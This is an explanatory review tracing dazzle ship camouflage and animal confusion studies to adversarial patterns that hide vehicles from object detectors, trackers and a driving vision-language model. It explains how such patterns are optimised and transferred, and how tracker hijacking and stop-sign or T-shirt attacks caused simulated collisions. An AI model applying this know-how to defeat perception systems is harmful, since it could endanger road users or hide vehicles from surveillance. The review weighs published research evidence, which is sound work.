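The observers on U-boats were human, so evidence from ship camouflage does not have to be generalised from people to predators. A U-boat commander had to aim ahead of a ship, so he had to estimate its course and speed. Murphy and Bellamy (2009), in *The Dazzling Zoologist*, trace an early scheme to John Graham Kerr, a zoologist who wrote to Winston Churchill at the Admiralty in September 1914. Kerr recommended strongly contrasting patches, citing the zebra, giraffe and jaguar as animals that are hard to pick out when they are not moving. The painter Norman Wilkinson's dazzle designs spread from 1917. Meese and Strong (2025) explain in *Blodgett's (1919) “Ship camouflage” 105 years on* that no paint can keep a ship invisible while the light, weather and sea change, so the designs aimed to mislead instead.

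Allied shipping losses from 1916 to 1918 do not show whether dazzle paint protected ships, partly because the totals combine painted and unpainted ships. *Dazzle camouflage* (Lovell, Sharman and Meese, 2024) reports that the enemy sank, damaged or captured 1,523 Allied ships in 1916, 3,725 in 1917, when the Allies introduced dazzle, and 1,649 in 1918. U-boat activity roughly tripled between 1916 and 1917, and adjusting for that turns the increase in losses into a fall of about 18 per cent. Escorted convoys began in mid-1917, and historians traditionally credit them with the decline in 1918. To measure the effect of the paint, the Admiralty would have needed the number of hits per attack on painted and plain ships of similar size, on similar routes and with similar escorts.

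In April 1918 the First Lord of the Admiralty wrote that it was hardly possible to judge the value of dazzle in war conditions, according to warshipsresearch's *British committee of dazzle painting* (2026), a blog post based on Admiralty papers. He asked for a small committee, including the Director of Statistics, to examine the results each month. The committee reported on 31 July and attached the opinions of seamen. One of them, the first officer of HMS Primrose, said that dazzle distorted two other ships a great deal, according to warshipsresearch's *Statement from the first officer of HMS Primrose about dazzle painting* (2026), but he was not trying to torpedo them. Scott-Samuel and colleagues call the Admiralty's 1918 analysis inconclusive because changes in paint coincided with differences in ship size and other changes in wartime practice.

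Later experiments tested the illusion directly. According to Popular Science's *The illusory reality of WWI dazzle camouflage, re-examined*, Leo Blodgett, an MIT student, painted model ships in 1919 and viewed them through a periscope. Lovell and colleagues showed 16 people computer images of a ship as it would look from 750 metres away, and asked them to turn an icon to match its course. A pattern of circles that shrank towards the bow, as if the ship were receding, shifted the apparent course by about 10 degrees.

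A 10-degree error in judging a ship's course matters more when the ship is approaching at an angle than when it is moving straight across the line of sight. Suppose a ship 100 metres long travels 750 metres while a torpedo is on its way. If it is moving straight across but looks 10 degrees off that course, the commander expects it to cover 739 metres sideways, and the torpedo still hits because the error is only 11 metres. If the ship is approaching at 45 degrees, it covers 530 metres sideways. If it then looks 10 degrees closer to side-on, the commander expects 614 metres, aims 84 metres too far ahead and probably misses.

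Lovell and colleagues also found a larger error that did not depend on the paint. Ships within about 30 degrees of side-on tended to look exactly side-on, even in plain grey. For ships coming towards the viewer, the twist added to this error. For ships heading away, it partly cancelled it, so the paint could make a commander's estimate more accurate. Western Front Association's *How effective was dazzle camouflage?* reports a similar conclusion from a re-analysis of such effects. The horizon bias weakened with experience, and simulated torpedo attacks suggested that the twist might have protected fast ships from commanders with little of the bias, a much narrower effect than the designers hoped for.

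The capture games are weak evidence about these ships because their targets moved much faster, crossing more than 25 degrees of the visual field per second. A 100-metre ship at full speed, seen from a kilometre away, covers only about 0.7 degrees per second. A truck crossing the view at 10 metres per second from 500 metres away covers about 1.1 degrees per second, so illusions of speed at 25 degrees per second also give little reason to expect that a pattern would protect its crew.

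### One animal among many

A predator hunting a group also has to single out one animal. Hall and colleagues argue that camouflage makes this harder by strengthening the confusion that many similar moving animals already cause. They found that matching patterns delayed people by about a quarter of a second, and they also measured how different the target had to be before people reliably found it.

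Ten people watched five moving objects for either 0.2 seconds or 1 second and then reported whether one was an ellipse. The program made the ellipse rounder after two correct answers and longer after a mistake, until its shape was near the limit of what the person could tell from a circle. People could detect an ellipse more than 80 per cent as wide as it was long when they had 1 second and a plain background, but it had to be less than 60 per cent as wide as it was long when they had 0.2 seconds and a matching background. Viewing time seemed to matter more than the background, probably because the eyes can fixate only once in 0.2 seconds but several times in a second.

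An animal that freezes when it notices a predator may need only a brief period of protection. The predator has seen something move but has not identified it, and must now search for a motionless animal that matches the background.

The experiment simplifies hunting because the participants knew in advance which shape to look for. A real predator can pick whichever animal is smaller, slower or further from the rest, and some of those differences may be easier to see than a slightly flattened circle. Confusion also depends on group members looking alike, so a visibly different animal loses protection, which biologists call the oddity effect. Similarly, a single striped truck in a convoy of green ones would probably be the easiest to follow.

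## How adversarial patterns defeat detectors from many viewpoints

An adversarial pattern on a truck only has to stop a detector from drawing a box labelled "truck", so the truck may still be as easy to follow by eye as a striped truck in a green convoy.

Designers of adversarial patterns have reason to expect them to work on moving objects, because the patterns don't depend on matching the background. Ordinary camouflage does, so a truck painted to match the trees becomes easier to see when it moves past them. Extra frames give the detector more pictures of the truck, but each one contains the adversarial pattern from a slightly different angle. If the pattern works from each of those angles, the detector misses the truck in every frame and the tracker has no bounding boxes to link. Optical flow still shows that something is moving, but not that it is a truck.

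How well this argument holds depends on how close a real pattern is to working from every angle, and on whether it works against the detector in use, which may not be the one its designers used.

### What the software minimises

Most of these attacks solve some version of the following problem:

minimise over T: E[C(R(T; v, d, ℓ))] + αS(T) + βP(T)

T is the pattern, a flat image that wraps around the vehicle. R(T; v, d, ℓ) is a rendered picture of the vehicle with that pattern on it, from viewpoint v, distance d and lighting ℓ. C is the detector's confidence that the picture contains the vehicle, and E is the average over random viewpoints, distances and lighting. S is a penalty for patterns that are too finely detailed, P is a penalty for patterns that are impossible to print, and α and β are the weights of those penalties.

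C can take several forms. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) takes the predicted box that overlaps most with the vehicle and lowers its confidence in the correct class, so a truck that the detector classifies as a bus counts as hidden. Liu and colleagues lower the confidence of every box that overlaps enough with the vehicle, whatever its class. *VFACamou*, a method for clothing viewed from drones, minimises the largest overlap between the wearer and any confident "person" box.

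To estimate the average, the software draws a few viewpoints at random, renders the vehicle from each, and calculates how a small change at each point of the pattern would affect C. It then adjusts the pattern slightly and repeats the process with new viewpoints. The calculation requires a differentiable renderer, which lets the software trace a change in the detector's output back through the picture to individual points on the vehicle. Using random viewpoints should make the pattern keep working during movement. The viewpoints need not be consecutive, although some recent methods do optimise over consecutive frames.

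The smoothness penalty S adds up the differences between neighbouring points of the pattern:

S(T) = Σ √((T_{i+1,j} − T_{i,j})² + (T_{i,j+1} − T_{i,j})²)

The penalty is low for broad blotches and high for fine speckle. Speckle is a poor choice because a distant camera blurs it. If a 1-metre-wide object covers 1,000 pixels when the camera is 1 metre away, each pixel covers 5 millimetres of paint at 5 metres and 4 centimetres at 40 metres. Black and white specks a centimetre across would be sharp at 5 metres but blur into grey at 40. When Liu and colleagues removed the penalty, their attack success rate in simulation fell from 82 to 68 per cent on convolutional detectors that they had not used to compute the pattern.

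The printability penalty P adds up the distance from each point's colour to the nearest colour a printer can produce, so a printable colour adds nothing to P. VFACamou uses a penalty of the same form to pull the pattern towards military camouflage colours. Lou and colleagues minimise only the first of the three terms.

### From printed patches to painted cars

Liu and colleagues trace physical attacks to Alexey Kurakin and others, who showed that an adversarial image could still work after it was printed. In 2019, Simen Thys, Wiebe Van Ranst and Toon Goedemé used printed patches to hide people from a YOLO detector, a fast and widely used type. A flat patch works only while it faces the camera, so the wearer can lose its protection by turning sideways. Patches on cars have the same weakness, because a patch on the door can't be seen from the front.

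Covering the whole vehicle solves that problem but makes the rendering harder. In 2018 Yang Zhang and others trained a second neural network to imitate a non-differentiable renderer, and in 2020 Tong Wu and others used a genetic algorithm to search for patterns by trial and error. Differentiable rendering then made it possible to optimise patterns directly, and FCA used it to cover a whole car. Naufal Suryanto and others then developed DTA (2022), which reproduced effects such as shadows, and ACTIVE (2023), which improved how the pattern maps onto the surface. RAUCA (2024), by Jiawei Zhou and others, added weather effects.

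In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested these patterns on the same simulated car against YOLOv3, the detector they used to compute their own pattern. The detector's average precision (AP) was 90.2 out of 100 on the unpainted car. It fell to 54.5 with DTA, 52.6 with FCA, 32.2 with ACTIVE, 13.2 with RAUCA and 2.2 with the new pattern.

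### Viewpoints that pull in different directions

Part of that last improvement came from dealing with a conflict between the viewpoints being averaged. A change that hides the truck better from the side may make it easier to detect from the front.

Suppose the software can adjust only two areas of paint, the door and the bonnet. From the side, where the detector is most confident, the best change is (2, 0), which brightens the door by 2 and leaves the bonnet alone. From the front corner, the best change is (−1, 1), which darkens the door by 1 and brightens the bonnet by 1. The plain average of the two is (0.5, 0.5), so most of the useful change to the door cancels out.

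Liang and colleagues rank the viewpoints, starting with the one where the attack is doing worst. From each later viewpoint's change, they remove the part that lies along an earlier viewpoint's change, whether the two agree or conflict. Here (−1, 1) becomes (0, 1), which makes the average (1, 0.5). The attack now improves twice as fast from the side. It gets slightly worse from the front corner, where darkening the door would have helped. If the detector's confidence rises at that corner, the corner moves up the order and gets priority in the next changes.

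Distance causes a different problem. A distant car covers few pixels, so the renderer takes its colours from scattered points on the pattern and the software updates only those points. A nearby car produces dense updates. Liang and colleagues filled the gaps by copying each update to the nearest points that had none. In their tests, this lowered the detector's AP more than reordering the viewpoints to reduce conflicts between angles. AP was 11.8 with neither correction, 8.6 with reordering alone, 3.5 with gap filling alone, and 2.2 with both.

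The detector's AP was zero at viewpoints 15 degrees or more above the horizontal, but 12.5 at ground level. The older FCA pattern had almost no effect at ground level, with an AP of 93.4 against 97.6 for the unpainted car. Liang and colleagues attribute the weaker effect at ground level to the wheels, which carry no pattern and are strong evidence of a car. Liu and colleagues found a similar weakness in earlier patterns, which worked well on the front, rear and roof but much less well on the side from a low camera.

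This weakness matters because a roadside camera has exactly that view of a passing truck. Liu and colleagues reduced it partly by blanking out random blocks of the pattern during optimisation, so that the attack could not depend on a few strong areas. Without this step, their success rate on unseen convolutional detectors fell from 82 to 76 per cent.

### The worst viewpoint on the route

A pattern can keep the detector's average confidence low and still fail at one viewpoint. Suppose a detector sees a passing truck from ten viewpoints. With pattern A, its confidence is 0.1 at nine of them and 0.9 at the tenth. With pattern B, it is 0.2 at all ten. The average is 0.18 for A and 0.20 for B, so software that minimizes the average selects A. But with a detection threshold of 0.5, the detector finds the truck once on every pass if it has pattern A, and never if it has pattern B.

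Lou and colleagues plotted where three earlier methods fail and found that the failures cluster around similar viewpoints. They think the vehicle's shape and its unpainted parts make those views hard for any pattern. Their method keeps a running difficulty score for every combination of angle, distance and lighting, and samples the difficult ones more often.

The ideal would be to minimise the worst confidence over all conditions, but finding the worst case at every step would take too long. They use a smooth substitute instead:

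J = τ log Σ exp(L_i / τ)

L_i is the detector's confidence under condition i, and τ controls how strongly the highest values dominate. With τ = 1, pattern A gives 2.518 and pattern B gives 2.503, so the software now chooses B instead of A. With τ = 0.1, the gap widens, with A at 0.90 and B at 0.43. The value for A is then almost exactly the detector's highest confidence for that pattern under any condition.

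The slope of J is a weighted average of the slopes for the separate conditions, with weights proportional to exp(L_i / τ). The software can therefore minimise J by drawing each condition with probability proportional to its weight. With τ = 1, it would draw A's bad viewpoint about 2.2 times as often as each of the others. This equivalence is exact only if the difficulty scores are up to date. Lou and colleagues present it as exact, but their scores are running averages over earlier versions of the pattern, so their method approximates J.

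In simulation, Lou and colleagues tested their pattern on six detectors from 5 to 20 metres away, in six kinds of weather and at angles from ground level to directly overhead. Their pattern lowered the average AP from 61.3 to 6.8, while the best earlier pattern lowered it to 13.3. Removing the extra attention to difficult conditions raised the new pattern's AP to 9.7. Removing the realistic treatment of light had a larger effect, raising it to 12.6.

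### Paint that keeps the same colour from every side

Realistic lighting matters because a simulated car can differ from any car a crew could actually paint. Lou and colleagues build their model from photographs with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as many small, fuzzy ellipsoids. The software draws a picture by projecting the ellipsoids onto the image and blending their colours. The rendering looks close to a photograph and is differentiable.

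In the standard version, each ellipsoid can have a different colour from each direction, which helps reproduce reflections. But it also lets the optimisation make the same spot on the door red from the left and green from the right. The attack would work well in simulation, but no ordinary paint could reproduce it.

Lou and colleagues prevent this by storing the surface's own colour separately from the light that falls on it. Each ellipsoid also has a roughness, a metallic value and a direction it faces, which the software uses to calculate its appearance in any lighting. The optimisation changes only the surface colour, so the pattern is the same from every side. A separate image model adjusts the background to suit the new light.

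### What survives printing

Critics have long pointed out that these attacks become less effective when the patterns are printed than they were in simulation. Lou and colleagues measured this loss most clearly. They printed several patterns, put them on 1:24 scale model cars, and took about 1,200 photographs of each in three kinds of light. The table shows YOLOv3's average precision (AP), where lower numbers mean a more successful attack.

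| Pattern | Simulation | Print, normal light | Print, strong light | Print, low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 91 | 91 | 92 |
| ACTIVE (2023) | 19 | 24 | 35 | 40 |
| Liang and colleagues (2025) | 12 | 23 | 64 | 82 |
| Lou and colleagues (2026) | 2 | 18 | 30 | 36 |

The unpainted car scores lower in simulation than in the photographs, probably because the simulation includes overhead views in which the detector often misses cars even without a pattern. This makes the simulated attacks look stronger than they are. The printed patterns had a harder test, because the detector nearly always found the plain model car.

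The 2025 pattern did much better than ACTIVE in simulation but much worse in print. The two were about equal in normal light, but the newer pattern had almost stopped working in low light. Three of its designers were on the team that ran this test, so careless reproduction by rivals is an unlikely explanation. A good score in simulation is therefore weak evidence of how well a pattern will work on a painted vehicle, or even of which of two patterns will work better.

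Lou and colleagues' pattern worked best, reducing average AP to 28.4. That is 4.4 points lower than ACTIVE, the best earlier pattern, which reduced it to 32.8. The 6.1-point lead they report is over a later version of RAUCA, which left AP at 34.5. Over three years, patterns improved a lot in simulation but only modestly on the model car.

The test also left out the hardest views, which are from lower angles. The camera was 30 or 60 degrees above the horizontal, like a camera on a low drone or a tall pole, and 20 to 50 centimetres away, which corresponds to 5 to 12 metres for a full-sized car. When Liang and colleagues printed their own pattern, they included lower angles, where it worked less well, as it had in simulation.

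Liu and colleagues report a smaller drop. They photographed a 1:18 scale model, and their attack's success rate fell from 82.1 per cent in simulation to 72.8 per cent in print on unseen convolutional detectors, and from 80.0 to 70.6 per cent on unseen transformer-based detectors. The two teams' results are hard to compare because Liu and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the detector's confidence is below 50 per cent, while AP also counts correct boxes with low confidence in the detector's favour.

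If a pattern prevented confident detection in 72.8 per cent of frames, a truck that crossed the view in 120 frames would still be confidently detected in about 33. Most of these studies photograph a vehicle from separate positions, so they can't show whether those 33 frames would be close together or spread along the route. The VFACamou study filmed a person in a printed shirt and trousers from a moving drone, but it reports success as a share of frames, which also leaves out the order of the detections.

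### Detectors the attacker has never tested

In a white-box attack, the designer can access the target detector's internals and calculate exactly how the pattern should change. A crew painting a truck would rarely have this access, and an attack without it is called black-box. The crew would have to compute the pattern on a surrogate, a detector they do have, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

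Patterns usually transfer only partially to detectors other than the surrogate, the one they were computed on. Liang and colleagues' pattern lowered the AP of its surrogate, YOLOv3, to 2.2, but left Mask R-CNN at 28.1 and the transformer detector PVT at 28.3. For VFACamou, the choice of surrogate made a large difference. The pattern computed on Faster R-CNN hid the wearer from that detector in 93 per cent of cases and from YOLOv9 in 56 per cent. The pattern computed on YOLOv8 hid the wearer from YOLOv8 in 67 per cent and from YOLOv9 in only 14 per cent. VFACamou's designers claim to outperform every earlier method, but the YOLOv8 pattern did worse than the earlier UV-Attack on five of the eight detectors.

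Liu and colleagues tried to improve transfer by optimising a pattern against four surrogate detectors at once. They first compared how optimising against different detectors would change the same pattern, since a second detector adds little if it leads to nearly the same changes as the first. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, which are closely related, worked much less well as a pair than two detectors of different types. A fifth surrogate brought hardly any improvement because the other four already covered most of what it would add.

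Changes to the pattern can conflict between detectors, as they do between viewpoints. Fooling two detectors may require the same change on the roof but opposite changes on the door. Liu and colleagues therefore divide the pattern into small squares and resolve the conflict separately in each one. Within a square, they adjust the changes so that those for one detector don't cancel those for another, and give more weight to the detectors that are hardest to fool. Working by squares instead of over the whole pattern raised their success rate on unseen convolutional detectors from 71 to 82 per cent.

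Their pattern also lowers the network's internal responses over the vehicle, which helps it fool detectors it was not optimized against. Without this term in the objective, success on unseen transformer detectors dropped from 80 to 65 per cent. The likely reason is that detectors use similar intermediate features even when they make their final decisions differently.

A defender might check a detector's output with a different kind of model, such as a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Liu and colleagues computed a pattern against one detector and one segmentation model together. The detector's AP fell from 93.8 to 46.6, and the overlap between the predicted and true vehicle pixels fell from 83.8 to 37.9 per cent. With a segmentation model that they had not used to compute the pattern, the overlap fell less, from 84.4 to 63.2 per cent. One pattern can therefore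 interfere with both kinds of model, although this one was slightly less effective against the detector than a pattern computed against two detectors, which lowered the same detector's AP to 41.5.

Larger and newer models are more resistant. Lou and colleagues tried their pattern on DINO and on GLIP, which learned from text as well as images. DINO's AP fell from 89.9 to 74.2 and GLIP's from 93.9 to 67.5. Both models still found the car most of the time, in simulation, under an attack that had almost stopped YOLOv3 from detecting it. Lou and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe it as effectively compromising the most advanced vision systems. All three vehicle attacks discussed here used YOLOv3, which dates from 2018, as a surrogate, so their best results may be weak evidence of how they would perform against a system with a current detector.

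### A driving model that answers in words

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes camera images and a written question and outputs a description or a driving instruction. Such a model may not produce boxes or confidence scores, so the objective must use a different C.

Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, attacked a model called Dolphins with a pattern covering another vehicle. In such a model, an encoder turns the image into features, and a projector converts these into a form that the language part can use. Kong and colleagues designed the pattern to make the features of the painted vehicle as different as possible from those of the same vehicle in normal paint. They targeted these features because the model computes them before the language part runs, so one pattern could disturb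 the answers to many questions.

In simulation, the attack succeeded in 78 per cent of planning tasks, 56 per cent of prediction tasks and 28 per cent of perception tasks, an average of 54 per cent. RAUCA, which targets ordinary detectors, averaged 24 per cent, and a random texture never succeeded. The low figure for perception suggests that the pattern often spoils the model's advice on what to do without stopping it from describing the scene correctly. If so, the pattern does not really hide the vehicle, although a wrong plan could be just as dangerous.

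The random texture is a useful control because it also changed the model's answers. On a scale where 1 means the same wording as the answer for the normal vehicle, answers averaged 0.60 with the random texture and 0.41 with the adversarial pattern. A language model may phrase the same advice differently after any change to the image, so measures of wording overstate the effect of an attack.

Kong and colleagues report a success rate of 78 per cent at 5 metres and 56 per cent at 10 metres, with lower success from lower camera angles. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 10 metres in less than a second. They acknowledge that the attack works mainly in white-box settings, and the experiment did not test a printed version. The experiment shows that replacing a detector with a vision-language model does not remove the weakness, but it provides much less evidence that anyone could exploit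 it on a road.

### Patterns that give themselves away

A pattern that fools one detector can be conspicuous to another. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022), Adam Van Etten reported that adversarial patches on vehicles were on average 24 per cent more detectable than the vehicles they were meant to hide. A defender could therefore train a detector to find patches and treat each one as a probable vehicle.

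This is a serious objection, because strong patterns tend to have colours and textures that are rare in ordinary scenes. It is stronger when the truck moves, since an unusual texture travelling along a road is an obvious thing to investigate. But the defender needs examples of the patterns to train on. A crew could also design their pattern to fool the patch detector as well as the other models, as Liu and colleagues do when they combine several detectors, although the extra requirement would probably weaken the attack.

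Newer methods are designed to make the pattern blend into the scene. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* uses an image generator to repaint a vehicle in a photograph. One version copies the vehicle's immediate surroundings, and the other copies something common in that kind of scene, such as grass in the countryside. The generator is trained to keep the vehicle's light and dark areas in place, so that its shape remains recognisable, and to make the detector classify the vehicle as background.

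On a set of everyday photographs, this edit lowered Faster R-CNN's AP from 85.6 to about 16. Two kinds of adversarial patch lowered it only to about 74 or 75, though a patch covers a small area and the edit changes the whole vehicle. The edits also transferred fairly well to other models. Those computed on Faster R-CNN lowered YOLOv8's AP from 90.7 to 39.0, and multimodal language models' accuracy at recognising that a vehicle was present fell from 87.5 to 31.8 per cent.

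The evidence that people would overlook these vehicles is weaker. Participants chose which of three methods best matched the reference area. They preferred the new edits to the two rival methods in 53 per cent of cases when the method copied the immediate surroundings, and in 85 per cent when it copied a typical part of the scene. VFACamou's colour penalty modestly raised a score for similarity to the background, from 64 to 75 per cent. Neither test had people search for the vehicles, so neither shows how long they would take to find them. The tests also didn't measure how easily a detector trained on such patterns would find the vehicles, so Van Etten's objection still stands.

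The image edits are also limited for a moving truck because each one suits a single photograph from one viewpoint, and the method doesn't model the vehicle's three-dimensional shape. Its designers acknowledge that a vehicle painted to match its immediate surroundings would need constant repainting as it moved. Matching a typical part of the scene avoids that problem, but the same paint would still have to work from all sides. In their physical test, they projected the edits onto small printed models and photographed them again. The detector's confidence clearly dropped, but a projector, unlike paint, can show a different pattern for each view.

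## How memory across frames defeats attacks on single frames

Even good printed patterns let a detector find a truck in some frames, about 33 out of 120 with Liu and colleagues' pattern. A system that treated each frame separately would repeatedly lose the truck and find it again. A tracker keeps a record of the truck between detections, and researchers who test whole systems argue that this memory makes up for most of the misses.

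### How a tracker starts and drops a track

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the most common tracker design in driving systems. The tracker stores a position and a velocity for each object. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating movement from noisy measurements, uses them to predict where the object will be in the next frame, and corrects them whenever a new detection box overlaps the prediction enough.

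Two numbers control this memory. The tracker starts a track only after the detector has found the object in H frames in a row, which keeps out most false alarms. It drops a track only after R frames in a row without a matching box, so short gaps in detection don't end the track. Jia and colleagues cite a recommendation to set H to 0.2 seconds of video and R to 2 seconds, which is 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames a second.

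A single detection resets the tracker's count of missed frames. If the detector misses a truck for 59 frames, detects it in one and misses it for another 59, the tracker can follow it throughout. This requires the predicted position to stay close to the truck, so it is harder to track the truck through a two-second gap in detections if it brakes or turns.

### Sixty misses in a row

Suppose an attack hides the truck in a share p of frames, and each frame is independent of the others. The chance that it hides the truck for R given frames in a row is p^R:

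| Attack success rate per frame | R = 6 | R = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12% | Less than one in a billion |
| 90% | 53% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 94% | 55% |

With R = 60, an attack that hides the truck in 90 per cent of frames is almost useless. Jia and colleagues derived the 98 per cent requirement, which *ControlLoc* repeats, from the fact that hiding the truck in 59 frames out of 60 (98.3 per cent) is not enough. The threshold is rough, since an attack with exactly that rate would have a 36 per cent chance of hiding the truck for all 60 frames. A 90 per cent chance would require a rate of about 99.8 per cent. The highest rate in the road tests that Jia and colleagues cite was 72 per cent.

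The requirement depends heavily on R, though. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that real systems usually use smaller values, and Wang and colleagues give R = 6 for Baidu's Apollo and R = 5 for Autoware.AI, both full driving systems. At these values, an attack that works in 90 per cent of frames has a better than even chance of outlasting the tracker's memory in any given stretch of R frames.

An attacker also gets more than one chance at a run of 60 misses. If the truck is in view for 120 frames, the run can begin at any of the first 61. That raises the chance of at least one run from 0.2 to 1.3 per cent for the 90 per cent attack, and from 55 to 88 per cent for the 99 per cent attack.

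Dependence between frames helps the attacker more, because it tends to make misses come in runs. In an extreme case, a pattern might hide the truck in every frame on nine cloudy days and in no frame on a sunny tenth day. The pattern works in 90 per cent of frames, and the chance of 60 misses in a row is also 90 per cent, rather than the 0.2 per cent it would be if frames were independent.

Real attacks lie between these extremes. One stop-sign pattern that Wang and colleagues filmed hid the sign from the YOLOv5 detector in only 41 per cent of frames on average. But the detector missed the sign in every frame beyond 35 metres, and in almost none between 5 and 20 metres. A car at 25 miles an hour takes about 0.9 seconds to drive from 45 metres away to 35, so at 30 frames a second the detector would miss the sign about 27 times in a row. That is enough for a tracker to drop the sign's track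 when R is 6, but not when R is 60. Designers can also optimise directly for long runs of misses, as they do for sequence-level adversarial clothing.

### Tracked first, or hidden from the start

The tracker's memory helps it keep following an object when an attack hides that object in single frames. But the tracker can be more likely to miss an object that was camouflaged before it came into view, because it discards isolated detections.

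The pattern that hides the truck in 90 per cent of frames lets the detector find it in 12 of the 120 frames on average. This example again treats frames as independent, with H = 6 and R = 60. If the tracker was following the truck before the pattern took effect, it loses the truck only after 60 misses in a row, which happens in 1.3 per cent of passes. If the pattern was there from the start, the tracker needs six detections in a row to begin a track, which happens in about one pass in 10,000. So although the detector finds the truck equally often in both cases, the tracker follows it in nearly every pass if it already had a track, and in almost none if it didn't.

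A background-matched truck at the edge of a wood would benefit in the same way if the detector picked it out only occasionally. The operator could raise the chance of starting a track to about 10 per cent by lowering H to 3, but the tracker would then also start more tracks on shadows and bushes.

Here the similarity between neighbouring frames helps the defender. The 12 detections may all come in one run, as the truck passes through an angle where the pattern is weak, and any six in a row would start a track. Lou and colleagues found that the failures of earlier patterns cluster around similar viewpoints. An attacker can therefore stay untracked despite scattered detections, but not if the pattern fails along a whole stretch of road.

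### Shifting a track instead of erasing it

Jia and colleagues argued that erasing an object's boxes is too hard, so they attacked the tracker's prediction in driving systems instead, with a method they call tracker hijacking. The attack makes the detector miss the real box and report another one slightly to the side. The tracker matches the false box to the same car and estimates that the car is moving sideways.

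Suppose the car's box is 100 pixels wide, and the false box is the same size but 20 pixels to the left. The overlap (IoU) is 80 / 120, or 0.67, so the tracker accepts it. If the tracker gives the new box full weight, it predicts that the car will move another 20 pixels left in every frame. In the next frame, the attack only has to hide the real box, and the predicted position drifts to 40 pixels from the car. One frame later, the detector works normally again, but the prediction is 60 pixels away and the IoU is 40 / 160, or 0.25. If the tracker requires 0.3, it can no longer match the car to its own track after only two attacked frames.

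Both memory rules now prolong the tracker's error. The false track can survive R frames without a detection, and the real car has no track until the detector has found it in H frames. With the recommended settings, the tracker can keep a phantom car for 2 seconds and miss the real one for 0.2 seconds. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car with the camera travels 28 metres in 2 seconds but less than 3 metres in 0.2. Pushing a parked car's track into the road, which could cause an emergency stop, therefore looks like a more serious threat than pushing the track of the car ahead out of the way.

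To test the method, Jia and colleagues drew 100 random clips from a set of driving videos and picked 20 by hand. They tried to move a parked car's track into the lane in ten clips and a driving car's track out of it in the other ten. The detector was YOLOv3, and the attack could change only a small area on the back of the target car. An attack counted as successful if the tracker could no longer match the car's box to any existing track once the attack had stopped.

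On average, the attack needed 2 to 3 consecutive frames, whether R and H were large or small. It succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time with three attacked frames, and 30 or 50 per cent of the time with one, depending on how the Kalman filter weighted new detections against its own prediction. An attack that only erased the car's box succeeded at most about 25 per cent of the time when it lasted fewer than R frames, and only because the camera car sometimes changed direction during the attack, which made the prediction wrong.

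These results apply to altered video files. The software computed changes separately for each frame, with full access to the detector and the tracker, whereas a printed patch has to produce the right false box with one fixed pattern. *Off the Rails* (2026) gives some idea of how much a fixed pattern weakens an attack, although it tested planners that turn camera images into a path without a separate tracker. Changes computed for each frame led to collisions in 38.4 per cent of cases, compared with 13.6 per cent for a single fixed patch. Jia and colleagues also measured only whether the car lost its track, not whether anything crashed. *ControlLoc* later demonstrated hijacking in the physical world.

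*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tested how a similar shift affects braking in simulation. The false data came from another car, not from a pattern in front of a camera, and the location errors stayed within half a metre. The victim car ran a full driving system, including a tracker. When a stopped vehicle partly blocked its lane and the attack shifted that vehicle's reported position aside, the victim braked late in 4 of 10 cases. The time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. Trackers handle missed detections well, but they protect much less against detections that are slightly wrong in a consistent direction.

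### Where the misses fall on the road

An attack on a car approaching a stop sign has to keep the sign untracked when the car reaches its braking distance. Hiding the sign later has no effect because the car can no longer stop in time, and hiding it much earlier has little effect if the detector finds it again before the car needs to brake.

Wang and colleagues filmed printed signs from 45 metres down to 4, measured how often each detector missed them in each distance band, and removed detections at those rates in a driving simulator. None of five published attacks, on four detectors, made the simulated car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles an hour in conditions where it stopped for the plain sign. At 30 miles an hour, the car needs about 15 metres to stop. Under one attack, YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the car was always tracking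 it in time to stop.

The simulation probably favours the tracker somewhat, because it deletes detections at random within each distance band and so breaks up the runs of misses that a real pattern would cause. But no arrangement of misses would help an attack that fails in nine out of ten frames at the distances where it needs to work.

The same study showed that attackers can fix much of this. Earlier designs optimised the pattern equally for all sizes of the sign in the image, but a camera records many more frames in which the sign is small. A sign of width L at distance D has an image width s = fL/D, where f is the camera's focal length. At a steady speed, the number of frames per pixel of image width is proportional to 1/s², so there are four times as many frames around 50 pixels as around 100. Wang and colleagues weighted the sizes accordingly and left out distances that don't affect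 whether the car stops.

With both changes, the car ran the sign about 70 per cent of the time on average, up from zero. The attack on YOLOv5 succeeded 100 per cent of the time at 35 miles an hour. At 25 miles an hour it succeeded only 10 per cent of the time, even after further adjustment, because a slower car can brake later, when it is close enough to the sign that the pattern works poorly.

How hard the car brakes matters about as much as memory. At 35 miles an hour, a car that brakes gently, at 3.4 metres per second squared, needs about 36 metres to stop. At that braking rate, the original attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 2 of 10 runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 5 of 10 with Autoware's. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs only about 20 metres, and the same attack caused no violations in either set of 10 runs.

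The claim that published attacks have no effect on a whole system also doesn't extend beyond stop signs. Wang and colleagues tested an existing adversarial T-shirt without redesigning it, and the simulated car hit the pedestrian in about 47 per cent of runs on average. At 35 miles an hour, the collision rates were 100, 80 and 60 per cent for the three detectors. The shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2, the oldest of the three, in 96 per cent of frames between 20 and 25 metres, just before the car had to brake.

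Other simulations also suggest that per-frame rates are a poor guide to what a car will do. *SoK* (2022), a survey of 53 papers on attacks and defences in autonomous driving, includes a test of stop-sign attacks in 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. The results for the detector often contradicted those for the whole car. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues, 2025), an altered stop sign delayed automatic braking, which a measure of missed frames would not capture.

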